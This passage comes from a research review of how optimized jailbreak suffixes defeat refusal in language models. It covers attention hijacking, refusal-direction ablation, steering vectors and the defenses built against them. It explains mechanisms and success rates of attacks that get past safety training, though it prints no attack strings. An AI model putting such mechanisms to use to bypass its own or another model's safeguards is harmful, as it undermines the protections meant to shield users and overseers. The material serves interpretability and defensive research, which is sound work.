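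The paper's abstract also says that larger models resisted both kinds of attack at the amount of computation used. However, the paper reports a test of model size only for the attack aimed at the output, using Gemma 3 models. The attack's success rate, again based on refusal phrases, fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. An even smaller model scored 100%, but its replies had become incoherent. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may encode refusal in more dimensions. A limited search could also fail on a larger model because the model has better safety training or because the search needs more steps.

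*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) tested the effect of model size more directly by removing refusal directions from Qwen3 models. Removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in the smaller models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Size can't be the only reason, because Arditi and colleagues had suppressed refusal by removing a single direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models are newer and can reason at length before they reply, so differences in training may matter more than the number of parameters.

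## Interventions on the flow of information from the suffix

We can't tell from measurements alone whether a model complies because its activation along the refusal direction falls, because its attention shifts away from the request, or because of something that causes both. Researchers have therefore intervened on the flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens, where the model computes the start of its reply.

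### Cutting attention and swapping activations

Attention knockout prevents one position from attending to another. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced it to trace how models retrieve facts. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, preventing the last position from attending to the sentence's subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's prediction by up to 60%.

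Each attention head gives every earlier position $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Setting a score to $-\infty$ makes the corresponding attention weight zero. The other weights then grow, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first position raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. A knockout therefore removes the blocked token's contribution and also increases the contributions of the other tokens.

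Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and a similar one about the Colosseum with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum sentence again, replacing one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation was enough to cause some of the difference between the two answers.

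A knockout tests whether the model needs a connection, and a patch tests whether an activation is sufficient. Both support causal claims because they change only the chosen part and leave the text and weights the same. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that patching results have many subtleties, as a simpler attack illustrates.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker starts the model's reply with a few words of agreement. Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the reply in Qwen2.5-1.5B with the average activation for harmful requests, and the model refused every time. The average activation for harmless requests had the same effect, so the patch caused refusal by disrupting the reply rather than by restoring the harm signal.

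Knockouts also need controls, but blocking an arbitrary stretch of text isn't a fair comparison, because some tokens receive a great deal of attention whatever the text is about. Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the forced opening, and compared this with removing the same total amount of attention from other tokens. Refusals rose from 3% to 24% with the knockout and were at 1% with the matched control.

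*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect patching assigns to one component also includes its interactions with others, a further problem that controls don't remove. In a well-known circuit in GPT-2, these interactions made some components look more important than they were and hid others entirely.

### Suffixes made for one request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) report the most thorough experiments of this kind on suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to optimize 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small chat model, each for a single request. They then tried each suffix on 741 requests and measured its universality as the share on which it worked.

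Most of the suffixes had a universality above 2%, meaning they worked on at least 15 requests. The strongest worked on 20% to 60% of requests, or up to about 445. The attacker's loss did not reward this, since each search used only one request. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* likewise found that suffixes optimized for one request could work on many others.

The wide spread in universality is useful for studying how suffixes work. All 1,200 suffixes came from the same search method on the same model, so differences in safety training or architecture can't explain the spread.

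When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix, the model almost always refused again. This result is less informative than it sounds, because a suffix can affect the first token of the reply only through the template tokens, so blocking that route should make the model begin with its usual refusal.

In a more informative variant of the experiment, they started the reply with agreement and then blocked the same connection from the suffix to the template tokens. This usually restored refusal, even though the opening was already in place and the later reply tokens could still read the suffix directly. The suffix's effect on the template tokens must therefore do more than produce the opening, and continue to affect the reply after it has begun.

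They also tested whether the activations at the template tokens are enough to make an attack succeed. They copied these activations from successful attacks into failed ones, leaving every other position alone, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. So, at least in this model, the few positions between the request and the reply carry most of the information that makes an attack succeed.

### How much of the template's content comes from the suffix

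The knockout either keeps a connection or removes it, so Ben-Tov and colleagues needed a measure of how strongly each suffix affects the template tokens to compare suffixes. They call this measure dominance.

At a template position, the output $y$ of the attention step is a sum of contributions $c_j$ from the positions it reads. Each contribution is an attention weight multiplied by a vector computed from the token at that position. The dominance of a group of tokens $S$ is the part of the total that the group supplies, measured along the direction of the total:

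$$D_S = \frac{\big(\sum_{j \in S} c_j\big) \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The contributions add up to $y$, so the scores of all the groups add up to 1. In an invented two-dimensional example, $y$ is (3, 4) and $\lVert y \rVert^2$ is 25.

| Source | Contribution | Product with $y$ | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 2) | 17 | 0.68 |
| Request | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.04 |
| Everything else | (1, 1) | 7 | 0.28 |

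The request's contribution is as long as that of "everything else" but nearly perpendicular to the total, so its score is much lower. A low score can therefore mean that the template tokens receive little from the request, or that what they receive points in a different direction from the rest. Similarly, a suffix can score highly because it receives a lot of attention or because its vectors are large and well aligned.

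GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes. More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant, with a correlation of 0.55 (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The correlation persisted among failed attacks, which suggests that high dominance is not merely a by-product of the model being about to comply.

A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55²). That is a lot for a single measure, but two suffixes with the same dominance can still differ greatly in how many requests they work on. Some other property of the suffixes must also matter, perhaps what they contribute as well as how much.

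### Damping the strongest contributions

To test whether dominance causes the attacks to succeed, Ben-Tov and colleagues damped the strongest 1% of contributions while the model was running. Attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, with only small losses on ordinary tasks. They also found that strengthening the dominance made suffixes more universal, by up to five times in some cases, with no extra computation.

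Evidence from both directions suggests that dominance is not just a side effect. By contrast, Ball and colleagues gained less than a percentage point when they rewarded suffixes for pushing against the refusal direction. The two experiments used different models and measures, so this difference doesn't prove that dominance matters more than the refusal direction.

One advantage of damping as a defense is that it leaves the other 99% of contributions unchanged. An attacker who could optimize suffixes with the damping in place would probably do better than these figures suggest, perhaps by spreading the effect over many weaker contributions.

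### Does the suffix crowd out the request?

These results fit the general-mechanism account, in which a suffix displaces information about the request from the template tokens, so nothing there triggers a refusal. The shift in attention that Arditi and colleagues saw in one small model would then cause the drop along the refusal direction. This account would also explain universality, because a suffix could hide the request regardless of its topic.

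The suffix only has to keep information about the request from reaching the template tokens. Later tokens in the reply can still attend to the request directly, so the model can still answer it.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests why this might not bring the refusal back. The researchers took the template tokens that open a reply, inserted them again partway through it, and tested how well a linear classifier could recognize harm from the activations. The signal was much clearer at the inserted tokens than in the text of the reply, and it grew clearer as the reply went on. A model may therefore represent the subject throughout its reply, but its assessment of harm may be easy to read mainly at the template tokens.

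There is also direct evidence that attention to the request falls. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, ran GCG on 100 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the last input token's attention to the request, divided by its value without any suffix. For Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. Adding any text takes some attention away from the request, but the ratio was still about 0.8 before the search changed the suffix, so most of the drop came from the optimization.

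The pattern was similar in the other three models and for two kinds of readable attack. As Hu and colleagues replaced more of an attack's text with a placeholder, attention to the request recovered and the attack succeeded less often. This still doesn't show that reduced attention causes the attack to succeed, since the placeholder also removes any other effects of the text.

Hu and colleagues built a defense that sharpens attention, so that each head concentrates on fewer of the tokens in the prompt. The defense made the attacks less successful, and they give two possible reasons. The model may attend to the request again and refuse, or it may attend to the attack text and miss what the user asked for. Only the first reason would support the idea that suffixes draw attention away from the request.

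### What the suffix writes

A suffix could instead contribute something that works against refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave this open, and a knockout can't rule it out because blocking a token also shifts the attention it would have received to the rest of the text.

Suppose that the request contributes 10 units along the refusal direction per unit of attention, and that it receives an attention weight of 0.8 when there is no suffix. One suffix contributes nothing along this direction but receives a weight of 0.75, which leaves 0.2 for the request and 0.05 for neutral text. Another suffix receives a weight of only 0.25 but contributes −16 units per unit of attention, with 0.6 left for the request and 0.15 for neutral text.

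| Condition | Suffix that crowds out | Suffix that writes against refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 8 | 8 |
| Suffix present | 2 | 2 |
| Attention to the suffix blocked | 8 | 8 |
| Suffix's vectors set to zero, attention unchanged | 2 | 6 |

In this invented example, both suffixes lower the refusal component to 2 and blocking attention to either one restores it to 8, so the usual measurements can't separate the explanations. Deleting the information the suffix adds, without shifting the attention it receives back to the request, would distinguish them.

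Damping comes close to this test if it shrinks the suffix's contributions without shifting their attention weight to the request. Its success would then favor the second explanation, but not decisively, because models rescale their activations before each step. Shrinking the suffix's part would therefore make the request's part relatively larger.

The best evidence that attack text counteracts refusal comes from *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026). Yin and colleagues traced the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B back to individual attention heads. Some heads, mostly in early layers, normally responded to harmful requests but became less active under successful attacks, while another group in the middle layers became more active. Yin and colleagues then separated the contributions of the request's own tokens from those of the attack text.

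The request's tokens contributed about equally to the two groups of heads. The attack text contributed about −1.5 to the early group and +1.5 to the middle group, measured in standard deviations from the average for harmless requests. If the attack text only took up attention, the early heads should have fallen to about zero, the level of harmless requests, but they fell well below it.

Yin and colleagues chose the heads based on how attacks changed the heads' activity, which may explain part of this gap. Their successful attacks, 176 for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2, also mixed GCG suffixes with readable prompts. The result therefore suggests that optimized suffixes work this way, but doesn't establish it.

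Yin and colleagues also intervened on the early heads, pushing the heads' outputs against the refusal direction without any attack text. Changing eight heads raised the rate of harmful replies from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Pushing a few heads against refusal is therefore enough to overcome it, although Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also use other routes. The effect stayed small for the first few heads and then rose steeply, so an experiment that changed one head at a time would probably have missed it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn about this kind of interaction.

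The two explanations may also describe parts of one process, in which a suffix draws attention and so gains the influence to suppress refusal. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* found that suffix tokens often become attention sinks, the tokens that receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. Punctuation and template tokens often play this role in ordinary text. In relative terms, amplifying the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. The study traced the effect to the sink tokens' contributions along the refusal direction, which added up across layers and lowered the refusal component.

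### What this means for shared features

If suffixes only draw attention away from the request, the features that models share explain little about why suffixes transfer. A suffix could transfer because many models treat the same sort of token as an attention sink, whatever concepts they have learned. If suffixes also add information that suppresses refusal, the shared-features account can still hold in a modified form, in which attention carries the suffix's effect. The safety classifiers mentioned earlier are a precedent, because attention carried the attack's effect but specific neurons produced it.

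Patching could help decide between these possibilities. Ben-Tov and colleagues made failed attacks succeed by patching in activations from successful ones. Kwon's experiment suggests a control that would instead patch in template activations from a harmless request the model had answered without a suffix. If this control succeeded just as often, a suffix would only need to keep signs of harm out of the template tokens. If it succeeded much less often, the suffix must put something more specific there.

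All the main experiments on dominance also used a single model with about 2 billion parameters and measured universality within it, so they are better evidence about why a suffix works on many requests than about why it works on many models. One could connect the two questions by running the same suffixes on two models and checking whether those that transfer are dominant in both.

### Why the start of the reply matters so much

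Capturing a few template tokens might not be enough if the model could switch to refusing partway through its reply. But Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so the model has learned little about how to return to a refusal after them.

Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply begins with harmful content and then switches to a refusal. They also trained it on harmless requests paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its usefulness. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

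| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on 330 harmful instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training examples contained no optimized suffixes, yet the success of GCG fell by half on one set of requests and by about 70% on the other. Much of a suffix's success therefore seems to depend on the model failing to recover from a bad start. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

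The forced openings lost over 90% of their success, noticeably more than GCG did. One likely reason is that a forced opening acts only at the start of the reply, whereas a suffix stays in the context and the template tokens continue to carry its influence. That would fit the finding that removing the suffix usually restores refusal, even after the model has started to agree. But extra training changes a model in many ways, so the difference may have other causes.

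In Kwon's experiments with forced openings, adding the harm direction to the activations in the first half of the reply restored refusal in 42% of cases, as often as adding it throughout. Adding it only in the second half restored refusal in 6% of cases, even at double the strength.

Kwon also repeated the attention knockout on the pretrained version of the model, which has had no safety training. Blocking attention to the forced opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. A version with 7 billion parameters gave similar results. The opening evidently keeps a reply harmful mainly because language models continue text consistently, and it can do this without switching off any safety mechanism. If the same is true when a suffix produces the opening, part of the suffix's success comes from ordinary text prediction, which all these models share.

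Safety training can be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that presents examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply, and the models trained this way resisted forced openings better. These models would be good subjects for the dominance experiments. If suffixes dominated their template tokens as strongly as before but rarely succeeded, that would show that dominating those tokens is not enough when the model can still stop complying later in the reply.

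## Can any prompt reproduce a steering vector?

Removing the refusal direction and adding a suffix can both make a model comply with a harmful request, and successful suffixes generally lower the activations along that direction. This doesn't show that a suffix is equivalent to a steering vector, or that both put the model into the same internal state, because two interventions can change the same behavior and the activations along the same direction while having little else in common.

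*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt can produce the activations that steering produces. A function is surjective onto a set if it reaches every member of the set, and here the function from prompts to activations does not reach the steered ones.

### Different prompts give different activations

The proof builds on a result from 2025. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al.) showed that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last tokens. "Almost surely" means with probability one. A collision is possible in principle but has probability zero, like drawing exactly 0.5 when picking a random real number between 0 and 1.

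For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-token activation in a model with weights $\theta$, and define

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The function $h$ is zero exactly when the prompts collide. The parts of a transformer are real-analytic, meaning a power series gives their exact values near any point, so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations rules out the first possibility. For instance, if the prompts end in different tokens, switching off every layer makes each activation just the last token's embedding. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the collision set with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a finite number of ordinary training steps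 can't move the weights into it.

The theorem assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding. But Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions, although some pairs came close. The smallest distance between any pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

The paper's algorithm, SipIt, uses this result to recover prompts from activations. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered every token of 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small.

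### Why steering misses every prompt

Mishra and colleagues start with a random steering vector. A counting argument explains why prompts fail to reproduce it. A set is countable if its members can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. Prompts are countable because we can list all those with one token, then all those with two, and so on. Each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and position, so the activations that prompts can produce are also countable.

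Steering moves an activation $r$ to $r + v$. This equals the activation $r'$ from some other prompt only if $v = r' - r$. Exactly one vector therefore gives a match for each candidate prompt and position, and these vectors form a countable set. A vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being in that set.

Real steering vectors are not random, though. Researchers usually compute them by subtracting average activations, so $v$, $r$ and $r'$ all depend on the same weights and might conceivably line up every time. To exclude this, Mishra and colleagues apply the earlier method to

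$$g(\theta) = \lVert r'(\theta) - r(\theta) - v(\theta) \rVert^2$$

and look for one choice of weights that makes $g$ positive. Suppose $r$ comes from position $i$ and $r'$ from position $k$. Switch off everything in the model except the embeddings $P_i$ and $P_k$ for those two positions, and choose them so that neither is a multiple of the other. Then $r = P_i$ and $r' = P_k$, and a prompt used to compute the vector contributes only if its length is $i$ or $k$. For the refusal direction,

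$$v = \zeta_k P_k + \zeta_i P_i$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the share of harmful prompts with length $k$ minus the share of harmless prompts with that length, and $\zeta_i$ is the same for length $i$. A match needs $v = P_k - P_i$, so every harmful prompt would have to be $k$ tokens long and every harmless one $i$ tokens long. Real sets of prompts mix lengths, so $g$ is positive for these weights and almost surely positive for a trained model. This argument covers one pair of prompts at a time. Since there are only countably many pairs, and countably many events of probability zero still have probability zero together, it extends to all of them.

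The proof also assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat prompts violate this assumption because they all end with the same template tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since in the simple constructions an identical final token contributes equally to both averages and cancels out.

An experimenter could still force a match at one position by picking a particular prompt and setting $v = r' - r$. But Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations almost surely differ again at the next position.

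### Searching for the prompt

Mishra and colleagues then looked for matching prompts in three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They subtracted the refusal direction on ten harmful requests and added a vector for an "evil" persona on ten other questions. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, with distances close to zero. It failed at the first token on steered activations for every model and prompt.

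The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so trying every token in the vocabulary there is a complete search. The test is also very strict, because if the first token failed, no later text could change the result.

Taking the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt, which the model answered in the normal, unsteered way. In those cases, the remaining distance was the length of the steering vector, since steering adds that vector to the original activation. The nearest prompt to a steered state can thus be one the model refuses, so overall distance is a poor guide to behavior.

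The same problem affects their other main experiment. They put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request, a known way to overcome refusal. In Llama, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added, even though the model complied more often with 32 or 64. In the other two models the distance rose only slightly, but no number of examples brought the activations close to the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector work by different means.

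That may be true, but total distance can't show it. Suppose the horizontal axis is the refusal direction, an unsteered activation is at (8, 0), and steering moves it to (2, 0). If the examples move it to (2, 9), they lower the refusal component exactly as much as steering does. Yet the resulting activation is 9 units from the steered one, while the unsteered activation is only 6 away. A long series of examples also changes much else that the model represents, such as the topics under discussion. A fairer test would compare projections onto the refusal direction, with equally long harmless examples as a control.

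In a smaller experiment, the prompt contained the steered reply and an instruction to copy it. Llama reproduced the reply word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. A model can therefore produce identical text from different internal states.

### Near matches

The theorem rules out exact matches but leaves open how close a prompt can come. For comparison, the set of finite decimals is countable and does not include the square root of 2, but the decimals 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on get as close to it as one likes.

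A model can read only so many tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and for any steered activation there is a nearest prompt. How near it comes is an empirical question that counting prompts can't settle. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ prompts of 20 tokens. That is far too few to fill a space of 4,096 dimensions with even ten points along each, which would take $10^{4096}$. There are about $10^{5107}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, which would be enough if their activations were evenly spread, but nobody knows how they are spread.

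Exact matching is also too strict a standard for comparing mechanisms. A steering vector a billionth of the usual length would have no visible effect on the model, but the theorem would still apply to it. Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that adding a comma to a prompt almost surely changes the activation, but we wouldn't conclude that the model handles the two versions in fundamentally different ways. Mishra and colleagues describe steered behavior as something that no real prompt exhibits, which goes beyond their proof about activations. They acknowledge that near matches and the effects of rounding remain open questions.

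There is some evidence about near matches from the opposite direction, where researchers start with a prompt and try to imitate it by steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, recorded how an instruction to show some trait changes the activations at each token of a reply. The change was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same everywhere. They measured the mismatch as

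$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} \rVert}$$

where each $\Delta$ is a change from the unsteered activation. Doing nothing scores 1. On sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) in Llama-3.2-3B, constant vectors at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, so they were a worse imitation of the prompt than no steering at all. They fell below 1 in later layers.

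Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a method that steers at every layer, with a strength that depends on the current activation. From the tenth layer on, the steered activations were closer to the target prompt's activations than those produced by other instructions for the same trait. If two differently worded instructions count as doing the same thing, then this steering and the target prompt should too. However, this method imitates a prompt much more closely than a standard refusal vector does, and a single direction per layer was not enough for some formatting instructions.

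### When a prompt and a vector have the same effect on attention

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when changing an existing token has the same effect as adding a new one. An attention head gives position $j$ an unnormalized weight $a_j$ and reads a value $u_j$ from it, so its output is

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j u_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Adding a prompt token $p$ adds $a_p u_p$ to the top and $a_p$ to the bottom. Steering the last input token $t$ instead changes that token's own weight and value to $a_t'$ and $u_t'$. The two outputs are equal if

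$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad u_t' = \frac{a_t u_t + a_p u_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

so that one token does the work of two. Suppose $t$ has weight 1 and value 2, $p$ has weight 3 and value 6, and the rest of the text has weight 4 and value 0. With the prompt token, the output is (2 + 18)/8, or 2.5. Without it, the head gives the same output if steering raises the weight of $t$ to 4 and its value to 5.

A steering vector can achieve this if it can set the weight and the value separately. Moving the activation of $t$ part of the way toward that of $p$ gives the right value, because values are linear in activations, but the weight will usually still be wrong. The theorem by Zhu and Zhu therefore requires a direction that changes the attention the token receives without changing its value.

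The result covers one head at one layer with all other activations held fixed. With several heads, a single steering vector has to meet all of their conditions at once, which may be impossible. The attention weights also depend on each position's query (the vector that determines its attention), so a steering vector that matches the prompt for one position may not match it for another. Zhu and Zhu show that the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from a set where the match is exact. Measurements in OLMo 3 7B followed this pattern, and errors tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered positions.

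For a safety instruction, they compared the vector built this way with an ordinary difference-in-means vector and found positive cosine similarity at every layer they tested. They call the two vectors "highly correlated" in the main text but claim only partial alignment in the appendix, which seems the safer description.

These results don't contradict the theorem by Mishra and colleagues, which is about finding a prompt that reproduces a given vector. Zhu and Zhu start with a prompt and look for a matching vector, which is easier because vectors can be adjusted continuously, while prompts are discrete. Matching the output of one attention head is also much easier than matching the whole residual stream at every position.

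The attention result led Zhu and Zhu to try steering only briefly, starting at the last prompt token. They tested four models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on five tasks, including refusing harmful requests. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply, with less damage to accuracy on other questions. It even influenced how models formatted a final answer after long reasoning. This makes steering look more like a suffix, which also acts through the last few positions before the reply. But Zhu and Zhu say they can't tell whether the effect persists through the model's internal state or through the text it has already written.

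### Is a vector that works a feature?

Comparing suffixes with steering vectors assumes that the vector represents something the model uses. Steering often fails, and recent work suggests why. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six chat models and 38 datasets of paired answers with and without some trait. They measured how steadily a model's preference for the trait rose with steering strength, and compared this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

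$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and each trace is the total variance within one group. The correlation was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation (0.76² ≈ 0.58).

They also built artificial activations from known feature directions. In these activations, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true feature's direction. This suggests that steering can fail because the vector is a poor estimate of a feature that does exist. The evidence is correlational, and nobody knows the true directions in a real model.

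Another possibility is that no single direction represents the behavior. Braun (2026) studied 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and found that steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples differed in similar directions. Braun suspects that a straight line poorly approximates how models represent the less steerable behaviors. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives a clear example with tasks such as adding days to a weekday. Steering in a straight line from one answer to another took the model's outputs far from their natural path, while steering along a curve fitted to the activations moved the outputs smoothly through neighboring answers.

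Success doesn't identify a feature either. Braun found that different kinds of training prompt gave vectors with distinct directions that worked about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general reason. For small changes, a vector $v$ changes the model's output scores by about $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

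$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect but point in different directions.

Their experiments support the weaker conclusion that adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector has little effect on the trait, but can change the output as a whole. Across two models and five traits, adding a random perpendicular vector hardly changed how classifiers rated the replies. But in Qwen2.5-3B, perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector shifted the raw output scores about as much as steering did. For formality, the shifts were 40.9 and 43.7.

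### What suffixes and steering can share

A suffix can't reproduce standard steering exactly. When steering is applied at every position, a simpler reason than the theorem is that it also changes the activations of the request itself, which a suffix can't do because it comes later.

Comparing projections makes more sense, but the result depends on the chosen vector. Suppose the second axis of a two-dimensional space has no effect on the output, so that (1, 0) and (1, 1) work equally well as steering vectors. A suffix that moves the activation by (−3, 3) has a projection of −3 on the first vector and 0 on the second. Someone who used only the second vector would wrongly conclude that the suffix doesn't move the activation along the relevant direction. A shared projection is better evidence when it holds for several vectors that all control refusal.

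Suffixes and steering can also share a downstream effect without sharing a state. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modeled how in-context examples and steering combine to make a model adopt a persona $c$ instead of its usual behavior $c'$. After a context $x$, the log-odds of the persona are

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

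In this model, steering shifts the first term on the right and examples add to the second. If the log-odds start at −4, the persona has a probability of about 2%. Adding 2 through either steering or examples raises this to 12%, and doing both raises it to 50%. When the model was fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on five personas, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

This fits the finding by Mishra and colleagues that examples and steering lead to different activations, since different activations can shift a decision in the same direction. The additive pattern alone doesn't show that examples and steering act on the same feature, because separate influences on a decision can also add up.

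Bigelow and colleagues didn't test optimized suffixes, but a similar experiment could. A researcher would remove the refusal direction from a model and then add an optimized suffix to the prompt. If the suffix works only by lowering the activations' component along that direction, it should have no further effect. If it still makes the model more likely to comply, it must also work in some other way. The test would need requests that the model still sometimes refuses after the removal, so that the suffix has room to increase compliance.
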